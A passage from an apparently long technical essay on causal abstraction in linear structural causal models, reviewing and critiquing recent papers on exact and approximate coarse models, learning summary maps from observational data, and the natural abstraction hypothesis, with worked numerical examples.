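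Felekis and colleagues tested the maps on data with increasing amounts of added noise. In the linear models, the ordinary method was slightly better on clean data, and DiRoCA was better once the contamination grew. On coloured images of handwritten digits with full contamination, the error was 22,201 for the ordinary method and 471 for the best of the other baselines. DiRoCA's error was 215 with the radius that the theory recommends and 48 with the best radius they tried. On battery manufacturing data, DiRoCA's corresponding errors were 297 and 268, against 320 for the ordinary method. The standard deviations were about 140 to 170, so the advantage there is much less clear.

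They also report that DiRoCA consistently outperforms the baselines when the modeller's assumptions are wrong, but this depends on the radius. In a linear lung cancer model with errors in the intervention map, DiRoCA's error was 459 at the recommended radius, compared with 306 for the ordinary method. The best radius gave 304, practically the same as the ordinary method, but identifying that radius would require access to the test results.

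DiRoCA averages over a fixed list of interventions, but it also protects against some interventions that aren't on the list. In a model with additive noise, shifting a variable is the same as adding a constant to its noise term. A ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the detailed model's noise distribution therefore includes every shift of size up to $\varepsilon$, even on variables that the experimenter never intervened on. It doesn't cover larger shifts or hard interventions that aren't on the list.

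## What must hold for a whole coarse graph to match?

Targeted causal reduction looks only for causes of a single target. But scientists often want a coarse model in which several variables affect each other and an experimenter can set any of them. A variable in the middle of such a graph is both a cause and an effect, so the same weights have to suit both roles. *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models* (Massidda, Magliacane and Bacciu, 2024) shows when this is possible for linear models and linear summary maps.

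They assume that neither model has cycles, that the detailed model's noise terms are independent, and that no effects cancel exactly. Each coarse variable $Z_j$ is a weighted sum of detailed variables, and those with nonzero weight are its *relevant* variables. A detailed variable with no weight in any coarse variable is *irrelevant*, although it may still influence relevant ones.

### Which interventions count

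The coarse model must match the detailed model's distributions under every hard intervention on one or more coarse variables. To set $Z_j$, an experimenter must fix all its relevant variables, because any that remained free would keep $Z_j$ random. They can be fixed at any values that have the right weighted sum. If $Z_1=X_1+X_2$, the pairs $(10,0)$, $(4,6)$ and $(60,-50)$ all set $Z_1$ to 10, so they must all have the same effect on the other coarse variables. Most of the conditions below follow from this requirement.

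Taken literally, the 2024 definition is stricter, because it admits every hard intervention on the detailed model and lets the summary map determine the translation, as Beckers and Halpern do. Fixing $X_1$ alone leaves the sum $X_1+X_2$ free to take any value, so it translates into the empty intervention, which leaves the coarse model unchanged. But fixing $X_1$ changes the distribution of the sum, so no coarse variable with two relevant variables could satisfy the definition. The proofs use only interventions that fix whole groups of relevant variables. In their 2026 paper, Massidda and colleagues avoid the problem by restating the definition so that each coarse intervention needs only some detailed counterpart.

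### Groups and paths

Two coarse variables can't share a relevant variable. Suppose $Z_1=X_1+X_2$ and $Z_2=X_2+X_3$, where the three detailed variables are independent with mean 0. An experimenter can set $Z_1$ to 0 by fixing $(X_1,X_2)$ at $(0,0)$ or at $(5,-5)$. The mean of $Z_2$ is 0 in the first case and $-5$ in the second, and no coarse equation can produce both means from the same value of $Z_1$.

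A strong abstraction between linear models with a linear summary map is therefore always constructive, so Beckers and Halpern's conjecture holds in this case.

The groups also restrict the arrows of the coarse graph. By Theorem 1 of Massidda and colleagues, there is an arrow from $Z_1$ to $Z_2$ if and only if every relevant variable of $Z_1$ has a path to some relevant variable of $Z_2$ that passes only through irrelevant variables. A single such path is enough to require the arrow, so if one relevant variable of $Z_1$ has such a path and another doesn't, no coarse model fits, whatever the coefficients.

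The field from the beginning, where rain wets the soil and wet soil feeds the crops, provides a small graph that fails:

$$X_1\to X_2\to X_3,\qquad Z_1=X_1+X_2,\qquad Z_2=X_3 .$$

The coarse cause is now a wetness index that adds rainfall to soil moisture. Rain reaches the crops only through soil moisture, which is also relevant. If a controller holds soil moisture at 0, five extra units of rain raise the index by 5 without affecting the crops. Giving rainfall no weight fixes this by making it irrelevant. The modeller could instead keep rainfall and crops and leave out soil moisture. The path from rain to crops then runs through soil moisture, which is now irrelevant, and the coarse arrow has slope $2\times3=6$.

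Theorem 1 can also rule out a coarse graph that fits all the observations. In an example from *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026), one variable $x$ determines two others by $m=2x+1$ and $y=3x+2$. The proposed coarse graph is the chain $x\to m\to y$, with $y=1.5m+0.5$. Substituting $2x+1$ for $m$ gives $3x+2$, so the chain gives the right $y$ unless someone sets $m$ directly. The detailed graph has no path from $m$ to $y$, so the coarse graph cannot have that arrow. It is also missing an arrow from $x$ to $y$, because the detailed graph has a path between them that avoids $m$. Anyone who knows the detailed graph can find both errors without running an experiment.

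The theorem needs the assumption that no effects cancel. Suppose $X_1$ affects $X_2$ with coefficient 1 and $X_3$ with coefficient $-1$, and both affect $X_4$ with coefficient 1. Suppose also that the coarse model keeps only $X_1$ and $X_4$. Two paths connect them through irrelevant variables, but the effects along these paths cancel, so setting $X_1$ doesn't change $X_4$. A coarse model with no arrow between them is therefore exact, which contradicts the theorem's conclusion.

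### Blocks, confounding and order

Irrelevant variables still contribute noise to the coarse variables. Massidda and colleagues define the *block* of a coarse variable as its relevant variables together with every irrelevant variable that reaches one of them through irrelevant variables only. If $Z$ is soil moisture, its block also contains rainfall, so the noise of $Z$ is $2U_1+U_2$.

When blocks don't overlap, the weights of this noise are

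$$s_j=(I-A_{jj})^{-\top}t_j ,$$

where $t_j$ contains the summary weights of $Z_j$ on its block and $A_{jj}$ contains the effects inside the block. Each entry of $s_j$ is the amount by which $Z_j$ changes when somebody adds one unit to the corresponding equation. The derivation for a single coarse cause used this vector twice, as the intervention weights $\omega_1$ for the cause and as $a$ for the target.

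Relevant groups must be disjoint, but blocks can overlap. Suppose the same rain falls on two fields, and the coarse variables are the soil moisture in each:

$$Z_1=R+U_1,\qquad Z_2=R+U_2 ,$$

with independent noise and rainfall of variance 1. Rainfall belongs to both blocks, so the coarse noise terms have correlation 0.5. An observer who finds a moisture of 5 in one field should expect 2.5 in the other, whereas someone who sets the moisture of one field to 5 should expect 0 in the other. A coarse model with no arrow and correlated noise makes both predictions correctly. With independent noise, a model without an arrow gets the observation wrong, and a model with an arrow from $Z_1$ to $Z_2$ gets the intervention wrong.

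So overlapping blocks confound the coarse variables, but they don't rule out an exact match if the coarse model may have correlated noise.

With disjoint blocks, the detailed variables have to follow the coarse causal order. According to Theorem 2, for any list of the coarse variables that puts causes before effects, there is a list of the detailed variables that does the same and keeps the blocks in the same order. Variables outside every block come last. A daily dose of medicine can violate this:

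$$\text{morning dose}\;\to\;\text{noon blood pressure}\;\to\;\text{evening dose}.$$

If a doctor adjusts the evening dose based on the noon blood pressure reading, the total daily dose is both a cause and an effect of noon blood pressure, so no acyclic coarse model can contain both variables. The modeller has to keep the morning and evening doses separate or drop one of them.

A coarse model with cycles can be exact in another setting. Rubenstein and colleagues consider a process $X_{t+1}=AX_t+E$ in which the noise $E$ is random but stays the same at every time step, and in which $A$ shrinks distances so that the process settles down. The summary map keeps only the values it settles to. If two shops each set tomorrow's price from the other's price today, by

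$$p_{t+1}=0.5q_t+E_1,\qquad q_{t+1}=0.5p_t+E_2 ,$$

then the final prices satisfy $p=0.5q+E_1$ and $q=0.5p+E_2$. The detailed model has no cycle, since each price depends only on earlier ones, but the coarse model does. It is exact for interventions that hold a price fixed at all times. A regulator who fixed a price for one day would leave the final prices unchanged, and no hard intervention on the coarse price could represent the temporary change.

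### The coefficient condition

A grouping that passes all these tests may still have the wrong coefficients. Let $A_{ji}$ contain the direct effects of block $i$ on block $j$, and let $m_{ij}$ be the coarse effect of $Z_i$ on $Z_j$. Hold every other coarse variable fixed and change the values in block $i$ by a vector $d$. The equations in block $j$ change by $A_{ji}d$, so $Z_j$ changes by $s_j^\top A_{ji}d$. In the coarse model, $Z_i$ changes by $t_i^\top d$ and $Z_j$ by $m_{ij}t_i^\top d$. These agree for every $d$ only if

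$$A_{ji}^\top s_j=m_{ij}\,t_i .$$

In other words, the effect of each detailed variable on the coarse target, counting only what goes directly from the variable into the target's block, must be proportional to its weight in the coarse cause. Theorem 3 of Massidda and colleagues establishes that, with the blocks in the right order, this equation for every pair of blocks is both necessary and sufficient. (The main text of their paper prints $s_i$ where the proof and the example have $s_j$.)

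Their Example 5 has two coarse variables, each the sum of two detailed ones, and a coarse slope of 1. Let $Z_1=X_1+X_2$ and $Z_2=X_3+X_4$, so that $t_1=(1,1)$. $X_3$ and $X_4$ don't affect each other, which gives $s_2=(1,1)$. The condition becomes $A_{21}^\top(1,1)=(1,1)$, so the outgoing coefficients of each source variable must sum to 1. Each column below contains the effects of one source variable:

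$$A_{21}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&1\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix}\ \text{passes},\qquad A_{21}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&1\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}\ \text{fails}.$$

In the matrix that passes, $X_1$ divides its effect between $X_3$ and $X_4$, while $X_2$ affects only $X_3$. The coarse model can omit this difference because a one-unit increase in either $X_1$ or $X_2$ raises $Z_2$ by one unit. In the matrix that fails, a one-unit increase in $X_2$ raises $Z_2$ by 1.5, so setting $(X_1,X_2)$ to $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$ gives the same $Z_1$ but different means for $Z_2$.

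In the paper's example, $X_1$ also affects $X_2$, which gives $s_1=(2,1)$. This effect doesn't change the condition, because an experimenter who sets $Z_1$ fixes both variables. But effects inside the target's block do change the condition: if a one-unit increase in $X_3$ raised $X_4$ by one unit, $s_2$ would be $(2,1)$, and each source variable's effect on $X_3$ would count twice.

The matrix that fails can be rescued by changing the weights of the coarse cause to $t_1=(1,\,1.5)$. With two blocks, a modeller can always choose $t_1$ in this way, unless the source has no effect on the target. This is the solution already derived for a single coarse cause,

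$$\alpha\tau_1=A_{0\Omega}^\top(I-A_{00})^{-\top}\tau_0 ,$$

with $\tau_1$ as $t_i$, $\alpha$ as $m_{ij}$ and the target block as block $j$. Kekić and colleagues obtained it for shifts, but the same equation covers hard interventions on the whole group, because both kinds test how changes in the source affect the mean of the target.

### When averages work

The averaging theorem of Rubenstein and colleagues, which summarises $n$ causes and $m$ effects by their averages, is a special case with the weights fixed in advance at $1/n$ and $1/m$. The effects don't influence each other, so the target's $s_j$ is just its vector of weights. If $A_{kl}$ is the effect of cause $l$ on effect $k$, the coefficient condition for cause $l$ is

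$$\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}A_{kl}=\text{slope}\times\frac1n .$$

This is the theorem's requirement that every cause have the same total effect $a$, and it gives the slope $an/m$.

The averaging theorem allows interventions on all the causes, all the effects or both. These are the same whole-group interventions that Massidda and colleagues use in their proofs. But the theorem allows noise of any distribution, even if the noise in the causes is correlated with the noise in the effects, because the coarse noise terms are averages of the detailed ones and may be correlated too.

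Rubenstein and colleagues prove only that equal total effects are sufficient. Equal total effects are also necessary for averages, since otherwise two settings of the causes with the same average would produce different average effects. This requirement is demanding in one of their motivating cases, which describes a brain region by its average activity. If the neurons act linearly on another region, their average is an exact cause of that region's average only if every neuron has the same total effect on that region's average. A weighted average could allow for neurons with different effects, but the weights would then depend on the target region.

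### One cause with several effects

The same difficulty arises in any coarse graph where one variable has several effects. The weights that suit one effect may not suit another. Suppose three variables act on two coarse targets as follows:

| Detailed variable | Effect on $Z_2$ | Effect on $Z_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 2 |
| $X_2$ | 2 | 4 |
| $X_3$ | 1 | 1 |

$X_1$ and $X_2$ can form one coarse variable, $Z_1=X_1+2X_2$, with slope 1 to $Z_2$ and slope 2 to $Z_3$. $X_3$ can't join them because it would need a weight of 1 to predict $Z_2$ but a weight of 0.5 to predict $Z_3$, so it has to be its own coarse variable.

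In their 2026 paper, Massidda and colleagues use this test to decide which left-out variables can share a new coarse variable. Two variables can share one only if their rows in a table like this are proportional. The rows of a valid group then form a matrix of rank one, which factors into the weights of the coarse variable and its slopes, up to scale and sign. For $X_1$ and $X_2$,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

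A grouping is *parametrically consistent* if some choice of weights and slopes makes it exact. In one example, two groupings pass all the graph tests, but for some coefficients of the detailed model, only one has an exact coarse model.

Proportional rows aren't enough if the table leaves out a target. Two variables' effects could be proportional across everything the expert has defined so far, but not once a new coarse variable is included. Massidda and colleagues describe a case where merging such variables gives a coarse graph that looks right but has no matching coefficients. Their algorithm therefore first adds only the coarse variables that act only on targets already in the table, then recomputes the table with them included.

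### How often coefficients fit

Counting equations gives an idea of how restrictive this is. Suppose there are three coarse variables, each with ten relevant variables, and arrows $Z_1\to Z_2$, $Z_1\to Z_3$ and $Z_2\to Z_3$. If the modeller has fixed all the weights in advance, each arrow requires ten equations to hold and has one free slope. That leaves nine equalities per arrow, so the detailed coefficients must satisfy 27 in total. If only the weights of $Z_3$ are fixed, the modeller can choose the weights of $Z_2$ to fit $Z_3$, and then those of $Z_1$ to fit $Z_2$. Only the nine equalities for $Z_1\to Z_3$ remain.

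Coefficients drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfy such equalities with probability zero. But if each coarse variable had only one outgoing arrow, the modeller could work backwards from the last target and fit each set of weights in turn. This is why a method for finding the cause of a single target can give an exact solution when a method for finding a whole graph can't.

In their experiments, Massidda and colleagues start from a coarse model and build a detailed one to fit it. For each source variable, they draw numbers that sum to 1, divide them by the entries of $s_j$, and multiply them by the coarse slope and the variable's weight. The coefficient condition then holds by construction. This is a reasonable way to test whether an algorithm can recover a known answer, but it doesn't measure how often real systems meet the conditions.

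Real systems might satisfy the equalities for structural reasons. In Beckers and Halpern's example of 99 voters, votes within a group are interchangeable if the outcome depends only on the vote count. In the field example, soil moisture carries the whole effect of rain, so the group needs only one member. Without such a symmetry or bottleneck, an exact match would be a coincidence. Felekis and colleagues regard all abstractions learned from data as inherently approximate.

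When a coarse model nearly matches, the harm from the mismatch depends on how people carry out the interventions. In the matrix that fails above, one unit of $X_1$ raises $Z_2$ by 1 and one unit of $X_2$ raises it by 1.5. Let the coarse model use a slope of 1.25, and let the noise in $X_3$ and $X_4$ have variance 1. Setting $(X_1,X_2)$ to $(1,0)$ then gives an error of 0.25 in the mean and a divergence of only about 0.02 nats. But setting them to $(5,-5)$ leaves $Z_1$ at 0 and lowers the mean of $Z_2$ by 2.5, a divergence of about 1.56 nats. No slope can reduce this error, because $Z_1$ is still 0. The coarse model is useful if experimenters usually move both variables in the same direction, but unreliable if they move them in opposite directions.

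### Several detailed models in one coarse model

All these conditions assume that one detailed model covers every variable in the coarse graph, but in practice different researchers often study different parts of a system. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) drops this assumption. A *causal embedding* maps a detailed model into part of a coarse one, so several detailed models can each cover part of the coarse graph.

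In their example, one detailed model of a forest covers human hunting, deer, squirrels and berries, and another covers wolves, eagles, red deer, fallow deer and squirrels. The coarse model has humans, predators, deer and squirrels, where predators are the sum of wolves and eagles, and deer are the sum of red deer and fallow deer. Neither detailed model covers all four coarse variables, but together they do.

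The definition of an embedding constrains only the graphs. If two coarse variables are covered by the same detailed model, the coarse graph must have an arrow from the first to the second, or a path through variables the detailed model doesn't cover, wherever some variable in the first one's group has a corresponding path to some variable in the second's. This is weaker than Theorem 1 of Massidda and colleagues, which requires a path from every variable in the first group. Schooltink and Zennaro measure agreement on interventions separately, as the largest error over the covered variables, and call an embedding consistent if the error is zero.

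So embeddings relax the requirement of coverage, but a consistent embedding of linear models with weighted sums still has to satisfy the coefficient condition on the part it covers. The equations Schooltink and Zennaro use to simulate the forest don't allow a consistent coarse model with these sums, although they write that defining one is immediate. As long as no population reaches zero, an extra wolf removes one deer of each species and an extra eagle removes two fallow deer, so both lower the total number of deer by two. But with the numbers of deer held fixed, an extra eagle removes five squirrels and an extra wolf removes none. One wolf and one eagle therefore can't count equally as predators in a model that includes squirrels. Schooltink and Zennaro prove that compatible graphs always permit some consistent coarse model, but not that one exists for a sum the modeller has already chosen.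 Keeping the numbers of wolves and eagles as a pair would avoid the problem, but the variable would be less simple.

Even consistent embeddings may leave the coarse model undetermined. Suppose one study covers $X$ and $Y$ and another covers $Y$ and $Z$. All three variables are Gaussian with variance 1, and the correlation in each study is 0.5. The correlation between $X$ and $Z$ could be anything from $-0.5$ to 1, because neither study covers both. Schooltink and Zennaro give a similar example with binary variables. They conjecture that the coarse distributions are unique if at least one embedding constrains every causal arrow and every confounding link.

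They also use embeddings to merge data. They drew 2,000 samples from the simulated forest for one model and 4,000 for the other, converted both datasets to the coarse variables, and estimated the joint distribution of deer and squirrels. The estimate's divergence from the true distribution was 0.34 with the smaller dataset, 0.77 with the larger one and 0.22 with the two combined. They attribute the improvement to the larger number of samples, but the dataset with twice as many samples did worse on its own, so sample size can't be the whole explanation. The comparison uses only observational data, so it doesn't test whether the merged model predicts interventions correctly.

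## What can be learned without intervening?

Targeted causal reduction needs thousands of runs in which somebody shifts the variables. A neuroscientist with brain recordings or an economist with price data often can't intervene. This is a serious handicap with Gaussian data because, without interventions, any linear summary of the candidate causes matches some coarse model perfectly. Observations may not even show which of two variables causes the other.

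### Why Gaussian data hide the direction of causation

The covariance matrix completely determines a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Two causal models with the same covariance matrix therefore produce the same data, however different their arrows are. In the field example, rainfall $X_1$ has variance 1 and soil moisture is $X_2=2X_1+U_2$, with noise of variance 1. The covariance matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

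Now suppose soil moisture causes rain. Let $X_2$ have variance 5 and let $X_1=0.4X_2+V$, where $V$ is independent noise of variance 0.2. Rainfall then has variance $0.16\times5+0.2=1$ and covariance $0.4\times5=2$ with soil moisture, so the covariance matrix is the same as before. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) shows that one can always reverse a two-variable linear model in this way if the cause and the noise are both Gaussian.

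The two models make different predictions about what happens when someone waters the field. If a controller sets soil moisture to 5, the first model predicts average rainfall and the second predicts rainfall 2 units above average. Data collected without intervening could not show which model is right, no matter how much there was.

A third variable narrows the possibilities a little. Rainfall and crop growth have covariance 6, but they are uncorrelated once we know soil moisture. This rules out a model in which rainfall and crop growth are independent causes of soil moisture. Three models remain: the true chain, the reversed chain, and a model in which soil moisture causes both rainfall and crop growth.

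### What two covariance matrices reveal

Suppose two teams have studied the same brain at different resolutions, on different days, without intervening. Each has a covariance matrix, and they want to know whether the coarse variables could summarize the detailed ones. *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (D'Acunto, Zennaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this setting.

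Their *semantic embedding principle* requires that the coarse model survive a round trip. If someone translates the coarse variables into detailed ones and then applies the summary map, the original coarse distribution must come back. For a linear summary $Z=V^\top X$, they satisfy the principle by requiring the columns of $V$ to have length 1 and be orthogonal to each other. Matching the two Gaussian distributions adds a second equation:

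$$V^\top V=I,\qquad V^\top\Sigma_{\text{detailed}}V=\Sigma_{\text{coarse}} .$$

The first equation is stricter than the principle. The sum $X_1+X_2$ allows a perfect round trip, since $z$ can be translated into $(z/2,\,z/2)$ and the halves added back together, but its weights $(1,1)$ have length $\sqrt2$ rather than 1. D'Acunto and colleagues choose unit length and orthogonality to preserve the geometry of the coarse space and make the optimisation more stable. If each coarse variable has its own group of detailed variables, the columns are orthogonal anyway, and the equation only fixes the scale of each coarse variable. That scale is arbitrary elsewhere in the theory, but here a team that switched from metres to centimetres would multiply its variances by 10,000 and might find that a map no longer exists.

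Two detailed variables with covariance matrix $\operatorname{diag}(4,1)$ show what the equations rule out. A summary $Z=v_1X_1+v_2X_2$ with $v_1^2+v_2^2=1$ has variance

$$4v_1^2+v_2^2=1+3v_1^2 ,$$

which lies between 1 and 4. If the coarse team reports a variance of 5, no unit-length summary can produce its variable. If it reports 2.5, then $v_1^2=v_2^2=0.5$ and four maps fit, because each weight can be positive or negative. One of them is proportional to $X_1+X_2$ and another to $X_1-X_2$. Adding one unit to both detailed variables moves the first summary and leaves the second unchanged, so the two maps translate the same intervention differently.

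With more variables, the condition is about eigenvalues, the variances along the principal axes of the data. Let $\lambda_1\le\dots\le\lambda_\ell$ be the eigenvalues of the detailed covariance matrix and $\kappa_1\le\dots\le\kappa_h$ those of the coarse one. A map can exist only if

$$\lambda_i\le\kappa_i\le\lambda_{i+\ell-h}\qquad\text{for } i=1,\dots,h .$$

If three detailed variables have eigenvalues 1, 4 and 9, the smaller eigenvalue of a coarse pair must lie between 1 and 4 and the larger between 4 and 9. Eigenvalues of 2 and 3 fail because the larger is below 4, even though both lie between 1 and 9.

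Passing this test doesn't guarantee that a map exists if the coarse variables must come from separate groups. Take three independent variables with variances 1, 4 and 9, and a coarse pair with covariance matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

If two variables each have variance 4 and their covariance is 2, their covariance matrix has eigenvalues 2 and 6, so it passes the eigenvalue test. But summaries of separate groups of independent variables are uncorrelated, so these two variables cannot be such summaries.

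Even an exact solution may not preserve causal relationships. The two models of rain and soil moisture have opposite arrows but the same covariance matrix. The map that leaves both variables unchanged satisfies both equations, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero. D'Acunto and colleagues acknowledge that the optimal map isn't unique and that only the true one guarantees agreement under interventions.

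### How well the maps can be recovered

In their first experiment, D'Acunto and colleagues reduced 12 variables to 2, 4 or 6. For each size, they drew 30 true maps. They gave their three algorithms the assignment of detailed variables to coarse ones and ran each algorithm from 50 starting points. All three brought the divergence close to zero, but the learned weights were far from the true ones with 2 coarse variables and came closer as the number of coarse variables grew.

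Counting equations explains most of this. When the groups are known, there are 12 weights to find. Two coarse variables give 5 equations, 2 for the lengths and 3 for the variances and the covariance, so the weights can still change in 7 directions without affecting the match. Four coarse variables give 14 equations, and six give 27. A very coarse model is the easiest to match because it has the fewest equations to satisfy, but this also makes it the hardest to recover from the match.

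The algorithms were also tested with the group membership of some variables hidden, in a smaller problem with 4 detailed variables and 2 coarse ones. When it was hidden for 75% of the variables, only CLinSEPAL, the algorithm that builds the grouping rule into its constraints, reliably put each variable in exactly one group.

The brain experiment used recordings of 45 regions from one healthy adult. D'Acunto and colleagues generated the coarse data by applying a map of their own to the recordings. CLinSEPAL recovered the map to 14 larger regions when it was given the groups. For 8 functional networks, whose membership neuroscientists debate, it found the right groups when little of the membership was uncertain and made some mistakes when more was. This shows that the algorithm can handle a realistic covariance matrix, but it can't show that the brain has a causal model with 14 or 8 variables,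 since the coarse data came from the map that the algorithm was trying to recover.

In *Learning Consistent Causal Abstraction Networks*, D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa (2026) extend the problem from two models to many. Their *causal abstraction network* has one Gaussian model at each node and a link wherever one model is a linear summary of another. To find the links, they first discard every pair that fails the eigenvalue condition. For the remaining pairs, they use a solver called SPECTRAL to look for weights that satisfy the covariance equation, without minimising a divergence. Because abstractions compose, they need not test $A$ against $C$ once they have found links from $A$ to $B$ and from $B$ to $C$.

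D'Acunto and colleagues tested the search on networks of 10 models, each with 2 to 20 variables, arranged as a chain, a star or a tree. They generated 30 datasets for each arrangement. SPECTRAL never reported a link that wasn't there, and with up to 100 starting points per pair it found nearly all the true ones. The eigenvalue condition ruled out none of the 45 pairs in this test, because the researchers had built the data by embedding the coarsest model in the finer ones, which gave every model the same nonzero eigenvalues. The finer models therefore contained no variation that the coarsest one lacked, which is unlikely in a real system.

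D'Acunto and colleagues again gave the algorithm the groups in advance, and they say they can't guarantee that it recovers the true weights. *Networks of Causal Abstractions* (D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa, 2025) is a longer treatment of the theory that allows mixtures of Gaussians and applies the method to five simulated trading agents. The returns come from real industry portfolios, but the researchers again constructed the maps between the agents. D'Acunto and colleagues write in the 2026 paper that real applications are still largely lacking.

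### How non-Gaussian noise reveals direction

The ambiguity about rain and soil moisture disappears if the noise isn't Gaussian. Suppose $U_1$ and $U_2$ are each $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. All variances and covariances stay as they were, and the best prediction of rainfall from soil moisture by a straight line is still $0.4X_2$. Only four outcomes are possible:

| Rainfall $X_1$ | Soil moisture $X_2$ | Remainder $X_1-0.4X_2$ |
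|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.6 |
| −1 | −3 | 0.2 |

The remainder from regressing rainfall on soil moisture is uncorrelated with soil moisture, but soil moisture determines it exactly. The remainder therefore can't be independent noise, so the model in which soil moisture causes rain is wrong. In the true causal direction, regressing soil moisture on rainfall leaves the remainder $X_2-2X_1=U_2$, which is independent of rainfall.

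This follows from the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. If two weighted sums of independent noise terms are independent of each other, every noise term that appears in both must be Gaussian. *AdaPS-LiNGAM* (2026) explains that regression in the wrong direction leaves a remainder that shares noise terms with the predictor, so the two are dependent when the noise is non-Gaussian. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) notes that a test for correlation would miss this dependence.

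Shimizu, Hyvärinen and colleagues (2012), in *Discovery of non-gaussian linear causal models using ICA*, use the idea to recover a whole linear model from observations. Their method, LiNGAM, assumes no cycles, no hidden common causes, and independent, non-Gaussian noise terms. It first uses independent component analysis, which separates mixed signals into independent sources, to find the rows of $I-A$, but not their order or scale. For rain and soil moisture the rows are $(1,0)$ and $(-2,1)$. Swapping them would put a zero on the diagonal, where $I-A$ always has ones, so only one order is possible. Dividing each row by its diagonal entry then fixes the scale and gives the coefficients.

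Shimizu and colleagues note that observations can never fully confirm these assumptions and that only experiments can verify a causal model. Madaleno, Pereira and Markham (2026) weaken one of the assumptions in *Coarsening Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models with Cycles*, showing that observations can identify a coarse graph without cycles even when the detailed model contains feedback loops.

### Abs-LiNGAM

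In their 2024 paper, Massidda and colleagues use non-Gaussian noise to learn a coarse model, a detailed model and the summary map between them. Their method, Abs-LiNGAM, needs a large set of detailed observations and a small set of paired ones, in which someone has recorded the detailed and coarse variables on the same occasion. It has four steps:

1. Fit the summary map to the paired samples by least squares, and set very small weights to zero.
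2. Apply the map to the large detailed dataset, which produces an equally large coarse dataset.
3. Run a version of LiNGAM on the coarse dataset to find the coarse arrows and coefficients.
4. Run it again on the detailed dataset, ruling out any path that the coarse graph forbids.

The last step relies on the path conditions from the previous section. If the coarse graph has no path from crops to soil moisture, no variable that makes up the crop measure can affect one that makes up the moisture measure. The algorithm can skip arrows from crop variables to moisture variables, which saves most of the running time because the detailed search is by far the slowest step.

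Massidda and colleagues tested Abs-LiNGAM on simulated models with 5 coarse variables, between 25 and 50 detailed ones, and exponentially distributed noise. They compared it over 30 runs with a direct search of the detailed data. With too few paired samples, Abs-LiNGAM ruled out paths that existed and did worse than the direct search. Once the number of pairs approached the number of detailed variables, it was about as accurate as the direct search and much faster.

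That threshold is expected from the first step, because each coarse variable is an exact weighted sum of the detailed ones, so every pair gives one equation for its weights. With 40 detailed variables, 40 pairs are generally enough to solve for the weights, while with 30 pairs infinitely many solutions fit. Measurement error in the coarse variables would raise the number needed, but the main experiments have none.

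Summarising can also weaken the evidence about causal direction. The noise in a coarse variable is a weighted sum of detailed noise terms, and sums of many independent terms tend towards a Gaussian. Exponential noise has a skewness of 2, but the average of 100 independent exponential terms has a skewness of 0.2. The simulated models have at most about ten detailed variables for each coarse one. A coarse variable that averages thousands of neurons could have noise so close to Gaussian that the third step would need far more data.

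Supplying the arrows also settles the direction, even with Gaussian noise. The 2026 algorithm by Massidda and colleagues, which groups left-out variables with proportional effects, takes the detailed graph as given and estimates those effects from observational data by regression. In simulations with three to five hidden coarse confounders, it recovered the missing variables and their weights. The observations provide only the sizes of the effects, so an error in the supplied graph would carry over into the coarse model.

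### How much information travels far

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, used a linear Gaussian model in *Computing Natural Abstractions* (2021) to test part of the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the idea that only a small summary of any part of the world is relevant to things far away from it.

One simulation used a network of 50,000 Gaussian variables laid out on a plane, each a weighted sum of its neighbouring causes plus noise. It computed the matrix of covariances between two distant neighbourhoods of 109 and 129 variables. If all the information one neighbourhood contains about the other fits into $k$ weighted sums, this matrix has only $k$ nonzero *singular values* (numbers that measure how strongly matched pairs of weighted sums vary together).

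The largest singular values were about 599,000, 122 and 0.19, and the rest were 0.001 or less. Allowing for rounding error, Wentworth concluded that at most 7 were nonzero and probably only about 3. When he compared the first neighbourhood with a third one, the two most important sums were almost the same as before, with correlations of about 0.996. As he enlarged a neighbourhood, the number of variables on its boundary grew but the summary didn't. In a network with random links and no geography, where few variables are far apart, the summaries had 10 or 12 numbers and agreed less well.

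This is good evidence that little information travels far in such networks, though the exact count is less certain. The singular values of a covariance matrix depend on the variables' units, so a small value could still represent a strong correlation between two sums that vary little. Wentworth also chose the size of the coefficients to fall between the point where noise drowns everything out and the point where one pattern dominates the network. He expected other sizes to give small summaries too, but for less interesting reasons.

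The experiment doesn't test agreement under interventions. Suppose $A_1$ and $A_2$ are independent variables with variance 1, and far away $B_1=A_1+A_2$ plus noise and $B_2=2(A_1+A_2)$ plus noise. The covariances between the two places are

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\1&2\end{pmatrix},$$

which has one nonzero singular value, and the summary is $A_1+A_2$. Now suppose instead that a variable $C$ with variance 1 affects all four, with coefficient 2 for $B_2$ and 1 for the others, and that $A_1$ and $A_2$ have equal amounts of independent noise. The matrix and the summary are the same, but adding a unit to $A_1$ no longer changes $B_1$ or $B_2$. Wentworth's simulation contains all the arrows, so one could shift variables in one neighbourhood and check whether the summary predicts the response in the other, but he compared only covariances.

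## When does a coarse variable hide differences that matter?

Doctors once thought that the total level of cholesterol in the blood was an important cause of heart disease. As Rubenstein and colleagues recount, researchers tested this by assigning patients to diets that changed the total. Some experiments found that a higher total increased the risk of heart disease, and others found that a higher total reduced it. The total is the sum of LDL cholesterol, which raises the risk, and HDL cholesterol, which lowers it. Two diets can therefore raise the total equally but have opposite effects on the risk.

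Let $L$ and $H$ be a patient's LDL and HDL, measured as deviations from the average, and suppose that

$$\text{risk}=0.6L-0.4H+W,\qquad T=L+H .$$

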